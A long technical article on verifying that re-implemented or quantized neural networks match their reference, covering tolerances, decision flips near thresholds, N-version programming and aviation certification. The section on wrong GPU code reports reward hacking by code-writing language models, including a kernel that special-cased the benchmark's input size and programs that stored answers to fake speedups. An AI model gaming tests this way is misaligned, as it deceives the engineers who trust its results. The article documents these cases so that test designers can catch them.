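*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, a 2023 study by researchers at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, uses the average error. The researchers built a small network twice from the same written description, once in PyTorch and once by hand in C++ and CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs. They ran the handwritten version on an embedded Nvidia board. They put 100 random vectors through both versions and averaged the error over the runs. In 32-bit arithmetic the average was about 10⁻⁷, which they judged acceptable because it is close to the precision of the format. They could not remove the difference because they could not find out exactly how PyTorch computes a convolution.

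The largest single error this average allows depends on the number of outputs. If a network has ten outputs and the researchers average absolute errors, 100 runs give 1,000 errors, and none can exceed 1,000 times the average, or 0.0001. If a network labels each pixel of a million-pixel image, the same average over 100 runs could include a single error of 10.

Daoudi, Alfonso and Cabot (2025), in *Towards Migrating Neural Network Implementations*, instead recorded the largest absolute difference between matching outputs. They built a tool that translates network code between TensorFlow and PyTorch, and tested it on five networks for images or text. The tool has to handle differences in convention, such as TensorFlow storing an image's colour channels last and PyTorch storing them first. For each test, they gave one version random weights, copied these to the other version and ran random inputs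 through both, 100 times in all.

The largest value was 5.96 × 10⁻⁸, or 2⁻²⁴, which is the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers from 0.5 to 1. Two outputs in that range would therefore differ by at most one step in the last place.

The random weights make this result weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues report that many of KernelBench's untrained deep networks have outputs so small that they are indistinguishable from 32-bit rounding noise. Two versions of such a network will agree closely in absolute terms even if one contains a fault. A tiny difference is good evidence that the versions match only if the outputs are much larger than that difference and change with the input.

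Daoudi and colleagues then trained both versions of each network separately, on photographs, house numbers or film reviews. The largest gap in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, for the image network VGG16, which reached 75.3% in TensorFlow and 77.5% in PyTorch. This result supports the tool's purpose of letting developers continue training in another framework. It provides little evidence about moving an already checked model, because separate training gives the two versions different weights. Engineers moving such a model should copy its trained weights and compare outputs on realistic inputs.

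### Wrong GPU code that passed

Benchmarks of AI-written GPU code have used several tolerance rules. KernelBench, for example, uses the same value for the absolute and relative tolerance, according to its code as quoted by Agarwal and colleagues. For 32-bit numbers, this value is ten times PyTorch's default absolute tolerance and 77 times its default relative tolerance.

| Benchmark | Inputs for each problem | Tolerance | Described by |
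|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Five random draws at one size | 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, 0.01 for 16-bit | Agarwal and colleagues |
| KernelBench-Verified | The standard inputs, then the same inputs times 3, 0.01 and −1 | 0.001 for 32-bit numbers, 0.01 for bfloat16 | Zhang and colleagues |
| SOL-ExecBench | Often about 16 sizes | Set from repeated runs of the reference | Lin and colleagues |

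*MultiKernelBench* (2025), which covers chips from several manufacturers, keeps the usual inequality and sets wide tolerances so that programs can use lower precision to run faster. SOL-ExecBench, from Nvidia, has the most principled rule, but its repeated runs measure only how much the reference varies. If the reference gives identical results every time, the runs do not show how far a correct target's results may differ from them when the target adds numbers in a different order.

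Zhang and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.001 because they believe 0.0001 rejects correct code. They estimate that rounding in a sum of a million terms causes an error of about 0.00012, and that the error from several such steps in a row can reach 0.0006. Both figures should be halved, because the estimate uses twice the correct unit roundoff for 32-bit numbers. The error from several steps could then reach 0.0003, which is still above 0.0001.

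Programs written by language models exposed weaknesses in every part of the test. For ReLU, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned the input unchanged if it had the benchmark's exact size. This is correct for positive numbers, and the code appeared to run 374 times faster than PyTorch. It did the real calculation for any other size, so testing new sizes would not have revealed the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues found it by testing negative inputs.

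Agarwal and colleagues treated a wrong softmax program as their best result for two days. It worked on blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row of probabilities added up to 384 instead of 1. A second program wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to be 283 times faster than the original. They looked into that speedup only because no GPU could move the data that quickly. They now also check that each row adds up to 1 and that the program has written its whole output.

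*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to its own benchmark, describes programs that passed the test without calculating anything. The test had just run the reference, and the new program's output occupied the same memory, which still held the correct answers. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) describes programs from Sakana AI's code-writing system that passed KernelBench with false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Such tricks included storing the answers to particular inputs.

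A human engineer porting a model has little reason to cheat, but could still introduce some of these faults, which look like honest mistakes. For example, GPT-5.5 calculated a variance by subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which loses precision when the two are nearly equal. The error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but rose to 0.236 when Zhang and colleagues tripled the inputs and to 0.089 when they divided them by 100.

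*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* estimates how common faults were that KernelBench had not detected. A language model looked for flaws in three generated programs for each single-operation task and wrote tests for them, and people then checked the tests. KernelBench had overestimated the rate of correct programs by 31%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, removed 43 of the benchmark's tasks because of problems such as outputs that hardly varied or were too small for the tolerance. The benchmark's developer, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, responded by repairing tasks where it could and replacing a few. It also added an optional generator that draws inputs from several distributions, and advised users to compare each program's running time with the fastest time the hardware allows.

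Du and colleagues found that Zhang and colleagues' stricter test detected 8.5 percentage points more of the planted faults than a test with the original inputs and a tolerance of 0.01. The new inputs accounted for 4.0 points and the tighter tolerance for 4.5. The stricter test still cannot detect faults that appear only at other input sizes, because its inputs always have the same size.

Some faults would pass at any tolerance because the test inputs don't trigger them. GPT-5.5 wrote a running-product program that stops multiplying once the product reaches zero and fills the remaining outputs with zeros. Its output was bit-identical to the correct one on all of Zhang and colleagues' inputs. But if a later input is infinite or NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result), the correct output is NaN, and the program returns zero instead. In a real system, a NaN may be the only sign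 of a broken sensor.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) proposes checks that need no tolerance. A re-implementation fails if it returns an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN, if it crashes, or if its output for the same input changes between runs. The last check is too strict if the reference's output also varies between runs.

Hidden reductions in precision are the hardest faults to catch with a loose tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, tests using KernelBench's inputs missed 78.6% of the precision faults that Du and colleagues planted. They missed 169 of 183 cases in which results were rounded to 16 bits before being stored. A tolerance that wide permits 16-bit arithmetic, so engineers who need 32-bit arithmetic throughout have to inspect the code or tighten the tolerance.

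### What to write down before the run

Another team should be able to repeat the comparison from its record and get the same verdict. Before the run, engineers should write down:

- the exact model file and the versions of the framework, libraries, compiler and drivers on both sides;
- the number format for storing values, for multiplying them and for adding them up;
- the processor, the number of cores and the batch size;
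- the inputs, with their source, sizes and ranges, and the seed of any random generator;
- the outputs to compare, the error measure, the tolerance and the reason for its size.

Ouyang and colleagues give a good example of how to record hardware and software versions. They list their test system as an Nvidia L40S GPU with Python 3.10, PyTorch 2.5.0 and CUDA 12.4.

Two runs labelled "32-bit" can use different arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues point out that one PyTorch setting makes recent Nvidia GPUs multiply 32-bit matrices in a shorter format called TF32.

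Missing details about the inputs can also make a test give the wrong result. When Agarwal and colleagues forgot to set the random seed before creating each model, the two versions received different weights, and three correct programs appeared to have errors of 140%. Du and colleagues at first guessed how strongly another team had scaled its inputs, and correct programs failed because the guess was far too high.

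Engineers should fix the tolerance before they see any results, because it can determine whether a target passes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 solved 95% of the single-operation problems at a tolerance of 0.001 and 71% at 0.0001. If a target fails and the engineers then decide that the tolerance was wrong, they should keep the first result on record and explain the change.

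The record should also include a trial of the test on one implementation that should pass and several with planted faults that should fail. Agarwal and colleagues made ten measurement errors during their project, and each led them to a confident but wrong conclusion. They found four of these errors by running a program they knew to be correct through the whole process.

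## When a small numerical difference changes a decision

Most systems turn a model's output into a decision by comparing a score with a threshold or picking the largest of several scores. Suppose an alarm sounds when a score exceeds 0.5. If the reference gives 0.5000001 and the target gives 0.4999999, the difference is well within the default tolerances of both NumPy and PyTorch, but only the reference triggers the alarm. An input on which the two implementations reach different decisions is a *decision flip*, and flips can happen even when both implementations are correct.

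### The consistent comparison problem

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with *N-version programming*, in which several teams independently write a program from the same specification. The versions run together, and a voting program selects the output that most of them agree on, so that a version with a mistake is outvoted. Because the versions round differently, the voting program treats outputs as equal if they are within a tolerance of each other.

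Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1987), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, showed that this arrangement can fail without a mistake in any version. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of Laura Pullum's textbook on fault-tolerant software, retells their argument with three versions. With made-up numbers, it runs as follows:

1. Each version calculates an intermediate value from the same sensor readings. Because of rounding, they get 0.49998, 0.49999 and 0.50001.
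2. The specification requires one procedure below 0.5 and another above it. Versions 1 and 2 follow the first procedure, and version 3 follows the second.
3. Versions 1 and 2 calculate another value and get 0.79999 and 0.80001. The specification requires another choice at 0.8, so these two versions now separate as well.
4. The voter receives outputs from three different procedures. They may be nowhere near each other.

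A single comparison does little harm because two versions still agree and, with a value so close to 0.5, either procedure would probably be acceptable. After the second comparison, each output may still be acceptable on its own, but the voter has no majority to pass on, so the system can fail where a single program would have kept running. In the journal version of their paper, Brilliant and colleagues (1989) point out that this can happen even in applications that seem to have only one correct answer.

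Pullum's chapter traces the problem to the specification, which sets the thresholds but does not determine every bit of every calculation. More than one output is therefore valid when a value falls very close to a threshold. Comparing two calculated values causes the same difficulty, because it amounts to comparing their difference with zero.

Re-implemented AI models make a series of comparisons. An object detector typically applies one threshold to a box's confidence and another to its overlap with higher-scoring boxes, and a rounding difference at either step can add or remove a detected object. A language model makes a comparison each time it chooses a token.

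N-version programming is also back in use. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) describes a new study that repeats a well-known experiment in which 27 students wrote the versions, this time with language models writing them. The post lists the fuzziness of floating-point arithmetic among the remaining difficulties.

### Why rounding first does not help

Rounding both values before comparing them moves the boundary at which a small difference changes the decision, but does not remove it. Suppose the alarm sounds at 0.5 or above, and both implementations first round to one decimal place. The values 0.49999 and 0.50001 both become 0.5, so the implementations now agree. But 0.44999 becomes 0.4 and 0.45001 becomes 0.5, so they disagree on a case where they agreed before. The boundary has moved from 0.5 to 0.45, and rounding has increased the difference between these two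 values from 0.00002 to 0.1.

Building a tolerance into the comparison has the same effect. If both implementations ignore differences of up to 0.01 above a threshold of 0.5, the boundary moves to 0.51, and the values 0.50999 and 0.51001 fall on opposite sides of it.

Brilliant and colleagues looked for a rule that each version could apply to its own value, without communicating, so that any two sufficiently close values would give the same result. They proved that no useful rule can do this. Suppose a rule must give neighbouring whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 the same result. Then 0 and 1 must give the same result, as must 1 and 2, and so on up to 1,000. The rule therefore gives every number the same result, so the system cannot distinguish a low value from a high one. The same argument applies to floating-point numbers because they also form a finite ordered list.

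The proof does not apply if the two values are always bit-identical. Otherwise, a tighter tolerance reduces the number of inputs whose decision can flip but cannot guarantee that there are none.

### When a numerical bound is enough

The *decision margin* is how far an output lies from the point at which the decision would change. For a classifier, it is the gap between the top two scores. If no score changes by more than ε and the margin is greater than 2ε, the chosen class cannot change.

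To prove this, let a be the reference's top score and b any other score, and let a′ and b′ be the target's scores for the same two classes. The top score can fall by at most ε and the other can rise by at most ε, so

a′ − b′ ≥ (a − ε) − (b + ε) = (a − b) − 2ε > 0

and a's class still wins. If the system compares one score with a fixed threshold, only one of the two numbers can move, so a margin greater than ε is enough.

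Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a slightly sharper version. A flip can happen only if the margin is no larger than the change in the top score plus the largest change in any other score. They studied the effects of slightly rotating or blurring an image, but their proof does not depend on why the scores changed, so it also covers a re-implementation.

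A set of measurements by Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, supplies a realistic ε. Rane converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with four common conversion tools and compared every decision with the PyTorch original's, on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. Across the strict 32-bit conversions, the largest difference in any score was 0.0045, so 2ε is 0.009. The condition then works out like this for two invented images:

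| | Top two scores | Margin | Worst case after conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case | 4.000 and 1.500 | 2.500 | 3.9955 and 1.5045 | The label cannot change |
| Near-tie | 2.000 and 1.994 | 0.006 | 1.9955 and 1.9985 | The label may change |

The two nearly tied scores may keep their order, as they would if both rose by 0.0045. All 34 of Rane's strict 32-bit conversions reproduced every decision. But one tool's default setting allowed the shorter TF32 format, which changed nine decisions by the image network MobileNetV3.

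Quantized models need a much larger ε. In one of Rane's examples, the original ResNet-50 classified an image as a golden retriever, with a probability of 0.14 against 0.12 for cocker spaniel. An 8-bit version classified it as a cocker spaniel, with a probability of 0.16 against 0.12 for golden retriever. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the golden retriever score went from about 0.15 above the cocker spaniel score to about 0.29 below it. The gap changed by about 0.44, so at least one of the two scores changed by 0.22 or more. With an ε of 0.22, the condition guarantees that the label stays the same only if the top class is at least 1.55 times as probable as the runner-up.

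An ε measured on a sample of inputs may be too small for the next input. Only a proof can establish ε, or top-1 equivalence itself, for a whole region of inputs.

Kalita and Singh offer a statistical alternative that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. To adapt it to a re-implementation, engineers run both implementations on 999 recorded inputs and record twice the largest score difference for each input. They use the 990th smallest of these values as the threshold. If a new input comes from the same source as the recorded ones, there is at most a 1% chance that its margin exceeds the threshold and its label still flips.

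Kalita and Singh used a different measure of the total change in the scores and tested the method on altered images. The bound held in all 84 of their runs. However, it is an average over all inputs and can fail if the inputs in use differ from the recorded ones. Bounding small probabilities also requires a lot of data, with at least 9,999 recorded inputs needed to bound the chance at one in 10,000.

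### How often flips can occur

According to Pullum's chapter, how often inconsistent comparisons cause failures depends on the application, so there is no general way to estimate it. But engineers can estimate it for a particular model from recorded scores.

Suppose a system compares a score s with a threshold t, and the target's score never differs from the reference's by more than ε. Only cases with a reference score between t − ε and t + ε can flip. That interval is 2ε wide. If p(t) is the density of scores at the threshold, meaning the share of cases per unit of score, the share of cases in the interval is about

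2ε · p(t)

With ε = 0.001 and a density of 1, this comes to 0.002, or 2,000 cases per million. For a classifier that picks the top class, the same formula applies, using the density of margins just above zero.

To estimate the density, engineers can count the reference's scores close to the threshold. If 1,000 of 100,000 recorded cases have scores within 0.005 of it, then 1% of cases fall in an interval 0.01 wide, and the density is 1. The density can be much higher for rare events, where most scores are near zero. If half of all cases are spread evenly between 0 and 0.02 and the alarm threshold is 0.01, the density there is 25. With the same ε, the decision could then flip in 50,000 cases per million.

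Only some of the cases near the threshold will flip, because a difference that raises the score can flip only cases just below the threshold, and one that lowers it can flip only cases just above. If the differences are distributed the same way on both sides, the share of cases that flip is about p(t), the density of scores at the threshold t, times the average absolute difference. With a density of 1 and an average absolute difference of 0.0002, that gives 200 flips per million cases.

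The direction of the differences also matters. If they average zero, about as many alarms appear as disappear. If the target's scores are always 0.001 too low, the system loses about 1,000 alarms per million cases and gains none.

The estimate assumes that scores vary smoothly, but some 8-bit models output only 256 possible values. If 3% of cases share the value next to the threshold, a change of one step can flip all of them. Flips also come in clusters when similar inputs arrive together. At 30 frames per second, a video camera takes a million frames in a little over nine hours, and a hard-to-see object may keep the score near the threshold for many frames in a row.

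Flips can still occur in use even if a test finds none. Rane calculates from zero flips in 7,854 images that the flip rate has an upper limit of 0.04% at 95% confidence, or 400 flips per million images.

The 8-bit conversions of image models whose accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's each changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of labels. The highest rate came from a version of ResNet-50 that lost only 0.15 points of accuracy. Of its roughly 320 label changes, 102 corrected an error, 114 introduced one, and the rest replaced one wrong label with another.

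Where the conversion largely preserved accuracy, most flips were near-ties. In an 8-bit version of DeiT, a small image network, 84% of the flips were among the tenth of images with the smallest margins. The 8-bit versions of MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, two compact networks, changed between 10% and 98% of labels, including many that the original had assigned confidently, because their outputs differed enough to cross even large margins. This contradicted Rane's prediction that small margins would identify the flips in every 8-bit conversion. An estimate based on near-ties is therefore valid only when the conversion largely preserves accuracy.

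It also applies only to the build that engineers measured. An 8-bit converter uses a small set of sample inputs to choose the range of numbers it will store. When Rane built ResNet-50 twice with the same tool and settings but a different set of 256 sample images each time, the two builds disagreed on 3.4% of labels, nearly as often as either disagreed with the original.

Rane also measured how well near-ties work as test inputs. Before converting any models, Rane selected the 200 images with the smallest margins in the original model from a set of 2,000 training images. At least one of these 200 changed label in each of the 40 image-model conversions that changed 0.5% or more of labels in the full evaluation. In two of those 40 conversions, none of 200 randomly chosen images changed label. One 8-bit ResNet-50 changed the labels of 51 selected images (about 26%) but only 2.4% of the full set.

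### Reporting near-ties

A system can report that a case is too close to call. The target then gives one answer if its score is above t + ε, the other if its score is below t − ε, and a warning in between. Whenever the target answers without a warning, the reference would have made the same decision, because the reference's score cannot be on the other side of t.

This is consistent with the impossibility proof because two implementations that both use the rule can still disagree near t + ε, where one returns an answer and the other returns a warning. They can no longer return opposite answers. The rule produces a warning in about 2ε · p(t) of cases, which is the share whose decisions could have flipped without it.

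Software can add the warnings for rounding errors automatically. *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs* (2018) describes a method that replaces each comparison with stricter ones that allow for the worst possible rounding error. The new program takes a branch only if exact arithmetic would lead to the same branch, and otherwise returns a warning. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (2020) describes how to generate floating-point code with these warnings built in from a program written for exact real numbers. If two implementations of the same exact program both have these warnings, they cannot give opposite answers. A quantized model is a different exact program because its weights are different, so its ε has to cover that change as well as the rounding.

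Brilliant and colleagues proposed that each version in an N-version system send the voter a *confidence signal* that shows whether any of its comparisons was close. The voter then ignores the versions that report a close comparison. But a value near a threshold is near it for every version, so several versions may report close comparisons at once, leaving the voter with few or no results to count. The scheme also requires fairly extensive changes to the voter and to each version.

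### Deferring to a person or a safe default

A warning is useful only if it leads to a sensible action, such as sending the case to a person. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) analyses the trade-off between undecided cases and errors for an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of each class. As the classifier leaves more of its most uncertain cases undecided, the error rate on the others falls or stays the same. The paper derives the smallest number of cases that must be left undecided to achieve a given error rate. Real models sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence, and sending near-ties to a person doesn't catch those errors.

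Deferring close decisions to a person takes little work for a good 32-bit conversion but much more for a quantized one. In Rane's 8-bit DeiT, 3.65% of labels flipped. Sending the 10% of images with the smallest margins to a person would have caught 84% of these flips and left about 0.6% of all images with a changed label. The person would have reviewed ten images for about every three flips caught. Some systems, such as a car's emergency brake, also have to act before a person could review the decision.

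The other option is a default action. If a missed alarm is much worse than a false one, the target can sound the alarm for every near-tie by lowering its threshold from t to t − ε. It then sounds every alarm the reference would, plus up to about 2ε · p(t) extra alarms. The two implementations still disagree on some inputs, but only in the safer direction. This does not work when both errors are dangerous, as when a car must either brake in front of a lorry or risk hitting a pedestrian.

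### Letting one implementation decide

Disagreements often do harm because two parts of a system act on different answers. Suppose a phone and a server both run the model and each applies the threshold. The phone may show the user that nothing is wrong while the server calls for help. Engineers can prevent this by having only one of the two machines compare its score with the threshold and send the decision, rather than the score, to the other.

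The decision is then consistent throughout the system, but it may still differ from the one the reference would have made. The phone also needs a fallback for when it loses its connection. The whole system depends on one comparison, so a fault there affects everything downstream. In an N-version system, this dependence defeats much of the purpose. Pullum's chapter describes a related remedy, *cross-check points*, but classes it as impractical. At these points, the versions agree on a value before any of them compares it with a threshold.

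How long a disagreement lasts depends on what the system stores. If each decision uses only the current input, the disagreement usually ends as soon as the input moves away from the threshold. If the system stores a decision but regularly recalculates it, the disagreement lasts until the next update. The chapter gives the example of an aircraft whose flight mode depends on its height above the ground. Two versions may briefly be in different modes near the switching height, but they soon return to the same mode after further height readings.

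Some decisions are permanent. For example, one version may mark a sensor as failed and ignore it from then on, while another, with a slightly different value, continues to use it. Their outputs can then differ indefinitely. For such systems, Brilliant and colleagues found no practical remedy except switching to a backup or a fail-safe system.

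## Deriving the tolerance from a safety requirement in aircraft software

Aircraft makers train neural networks on large servers and then rewrite them for a flight computer, often in C. The makers have to show that the rewritten version is still accurate enough for its job before a regulator approves it. Engineers at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have proposed deriving the tolerance from that accuracy requirement. If the trained model is more accurate than it needs to be, the surplus becomes the allowance for differences between the two versions.

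### What EASA asks of the implemented model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA, set out its expectations in March 2024 in the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning. The concept paper is guidance and has no legal force of its own, but EASA already applies it to individual projects through special conditions, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. For the step from trained model to flight computer, it asks engineers to:

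- write down the requirements for the implementation, including the expected tolerances for comparing its outputs with the trained model's (objective IMP-01);
- identify every conversion and optimisation step and check its effect on the model's behaviour (IMP-04);
- verify that no step has adversely altered the properties that the model must keep (IMP-06);
- assess how differences between the training platform and the platform used for verification, such as different mathematical libraries, could affect the model (IMP-07);
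- measure the implemented model's performance on the test data (IMP-08), its stability under disturbances such as sensor noise (IMP-09) and its robustness in adverse conditions such as fog (IMP-10);
- test it against its requirements on the target hardware, and again together with the sensors and other systems it connects to (IMP-11).

EASA gives no number for the tolerance and no method for choosing one, but the tolerance determines how engineers may treat a change of number format. During implementation, EASA allows only optimisations that leave the model's behaviour and performance unaffected, within the expected tolerances. Its examples include a switch to fixed-point arithmetic. If an optimisation does affect behaviour, engineers have to go back and verify it as part of the trained model. A team whose 8-bit version exceeds the tolerance can therefore make that version the new reference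 and check it against the true answers.

Valot and colleagues expect semantics preservation to spare engineers a second verification on the target platform. EASA's concept paper removes less of this work, because IMP-08 to IMP-10 call for new measurements on the implemented model even if it has passed a tolerance test. EASA also lets a team skip the analysis of platform differences if it verifies all the model's properties on the target platform.

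A tolerance test is still useful where a full retest is difficult. For example, the company that programs the flight computer may not have the true answers, or the computer may be too slow to run every verification case. The test also detects faults too small to change the measured accuracy.

### The status of ED-324 in December 2026

Regulators usually accept a standard written by industry as a way to comply with their rules. For machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, that standard is meant to be ED-324, also numbered ARP6983. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing it through a joint committee they created in 2019.

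The standard is late. An earlier version of the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, gave a target date of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the target was June 2026, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US regulator, and the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. It expects to publish the supporting information and worked use cases in June 2027. Engineers who design a test around the draft should expect its wording to change.

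The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service. Aviation grades software by the consequences of a failure, from level A, the most critical, downwards. The draft covers nothing more critical than level C, which Valot and colleagues equate with failure conditions classed as "major". EASA's present policy also provides no way to approve a neural network at level A or B.

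In the draft, a document called the machine learning model description connects training to implementation. It must define every operation in the network and how the operations fit together, so that programmers can implement the network without guessing. The target must then preserve what the description specifies. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers must assess fidelity to the trained model with the software and hardware items running together, because they cannot verify it by checking each item separately. If a network is split between a processor and an accelerator chip, for example, two separate comparisons would not be enough.

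EASA's rules are also unfinished. EASA (2026) lists proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, and a proposed third issue of the concept paper, published in June 2026. Comments on the specifications closed in March, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. It has agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the deployed system. The FAA expects direct evidence about that system, including its expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input. A tolerance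 test can support this evidence but not replace it.

### Dividing the permitted error

Valot and colleagues reject two existing options as extreme. In the first, engineers repeat every verification step on the target and correct the implementation whenever a property fails. In the second, they work out exactly what the training software does and reproduce it bit for bit, which takes a great deal of work and has to be redone when the software changes.

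Their alternative divides the permitted error between training and implementation. Suppose the aircraft needs some error measure M to be at most R. The trained model has to do better than that by a *budget* g, and the difference between the two implementations must be small enough to use up no more than g. With r for the reference's output and t for the target's, the rule is:

if M(reference) ≤ R − g, and |t − r| ≤ ε on every test input, then M(target) ≤ R

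For measures where higher is better, such as accuracy, the reference must instead reach R + g. Engineers have to find a formula that links g to ε for each measure. They calculate the largest ε that each requirement allows and take the smallest of these values as the tolerance.

The formula for the maximum error takes one line. If y is the true value, then

|t − y| = |(t − r) + (r − y)| ≤ |t − r| + |r − y| ≤ ε + (the reference's largest error)

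The target's largest error can therefore exceed the reference's by at most ε, so g = ε. If the requirement is 1.0 and the reference's largest error is 0.55, the tolerance is 0.45.

The bias is the average of the signed errors, so it shows whether a model tends to guess too high or too low. Averaging the same identity over all test inputs gives

bias of target = average of (t − r) + bias of reference

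The first term lies between −ε and ε, so the size of the bias can grow by at most ε, and again g = ε. With a requirement of 0.03 and a reference bias of −0.017, the tolerance is 0.03 − 0.017 = 0.013. The paper's formula for this tolerance contains a misprint. It subtracts the reference's largest error from the requirement, which here would give 0.03 − 0.55, a negative number. The derivation beside it and the published results both use the bias.

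If the trained model only just meets a requirement, there is no surplus to divide, so the tolerance is zero and the target must be bit-identical. Engineers can avoid this by estimating how large ε will be on the hardware they plan to use, calculating the budget, and training the model until it beats the requirement by that much.

### Four levels of replication

How small ε can be depends on how much the model description specifies. Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail, each of which includes the one before:

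| Level | What the description specifies | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formula of each operation and the connections between operations | The number format |
| SL1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result is out of range | The order of additions |
| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations used for functions such as exp | Fused operations and extra digits kept by the hardware |
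| SL3 | Where the hardware stores each value, which unit performs each operation and how it rounds | Nothing: the outputs are bit-identical |

The out-of-range rule at SL1 matters most for short integers. An 8-bit integer ranges from −128 to 127, so it can't hold the result of 127 + 1. One implementation might return 127 while another wraps around to −128, a difference too large to be caused by rounding.

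The gap between SL2 and SL3 is harder to see in the source code. Some processors keep extra digits while a number is in a *register*, a storage slot inside the processor, and round it when the program moves it to memory. The compiler adds such a move whenever it runs out of registers, so two programs with the same operations in the same order can round at different points. In C, programmers can force the rounding by declaring a variable *volatile*, which makes the program store it in memory every time.

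A more detailed description leaves less room for differences, so ε shrinks and the trained model needs a smaller surplus. However, it takes more work to write and follow. ONNX, a widely used file format for exchanging models, reaches only the lowest level. Valot and colleagues find that some of its definitions lack critical details and that it does not specify out-of-range behaviour, which SL1 requires. Two code generators can both follow an ONNX file correctly and still produce programs with different outputs. A working group is writing a stricter version, called SONNX, for safety-related uses.

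### The aircraft-weight example

Valot and colleagues tried the method on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. The network takes a series of 16 samples, each with 20 measurements, and outputs a single number. They trained it in Keras in 32-bit arithmetic and exported it to ONNX. None of the code generators they considered could handle the network's main operation, so they rebuilt it by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated C code from that. They compiled the code without optimisation and ran it on an NXP T1042 embedded processor.

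The test set had 4,288 samples with known weights. The model's designer supplied eight requirements, and each gave its own tolerance:

| Measure | Trained model | Required | Published tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error | 0.55 | at most 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.053 | at most 0.07 | 0.017 |
| Mean squared error | 0.005 | at most 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Mean absolute percentage error | 0.079 | at most 0.09 | 0.009 |
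| R² | 0.841 | at least 0.83 | 0.008 |
| Explained variance | 0.849 | at least 0.83 | 0.013 |
| Variance of the errors | 0.005 | at most 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Bias | −0.017 | at most 0.03 either way | 0.012 |

R² compares the model's mean squared error with the variance of the true values:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that always outputs the average of the true values. Explained variance is similar but ignores a constant offset. R² allowed the smallest difference, so its tolerance of 0.008 became the limit for the whole test.

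The C code on the embedded processor differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007. Valot and colleagues tested other number formats on an Intel server, using a modified version of ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX models. Half precision passed, differing by at most 0.003, but bfloat16, which keeps fewer significant bits, differed by 0.02 and failed. 16-bit and 14-bit integers passed, with differences of 0.0004 and 0.002, while 12-bit and 10-bit integers failed.

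The double-precision version also differed from the trained model, by 0.0000006, although it is far more accurate than either 32-bit version. Most of the difference measured on the embedded processor may therefore come from rounding in the trained model used as the reference.

### An error in the budget for squared error

The tolerance of 0.008 is too large to guarantee the R² requirement. The mistake is in the formula for the mean squared error, on which R² depends. Call the reference's error on one input δ and the difference between the two implementations d. The target's error is then δ + d, and its square is

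(δ + d)² = δ² + d² + 2dδ

Averaged over the test set, the first term is the reference's mean squared error and the second is at most ε². In their appendix, Valot and colleagues state that the average of dδ is at most ε times the size of the bias, which gives a budget of

g = ε² + 2ε · |bias|

They do not prove that step, and it is not true in general. It holds if every difference is the same, because the target is then shifted by a constant. It also holds if all the reference's errors have the same sign. Otherwise, positive and negative errors cancel in the bias, but their effects on the squared error need not cancel.

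A test set of two inputs is enough to show the problem. Suppose the reference's errors are +0.1 and −0.1, so its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 0.01. The target differs from the reference by 0.01 on each input, in the direction that increases the error, so its errors are +0.11 and −0.11. Its mean squared error is 0.0121, but the published formula allows a rise of only 0.0001, to 0.0101.

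The worst case occurs when every difference has its full size and pushes the output further from the truth. The average of dδ is then ε times the mean absolute error, so the correct budget is

g = ε² + 2ε · (mean absolute error)

For the weight estimator, this replaces 0.017 with 0.053. The published figures imply that the true weights have a variance of about 0.005 / 0.159, or 0.031. The trained model beats the required R² by 0.011, so the mean squared error may rise by 0.011 × 0.031, or about 0.00035. The two formulas then give:

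| Difference ε | Rise by the published formula | Rise in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.00011 | 0.00033 |
| 0.0035 | 0.00013 | 0.00038 (too large) |
| 0.008 | 0.00034 | 0.00091 (too large) |

The correct tolerance is about 0.003. A target within the published tolerance of 0.008 could have an R² as low as 0.81, below the required 0.83. The budgets for variance and explained variance contain the same mistake, but R² still gives the smallest tolerance after correction.

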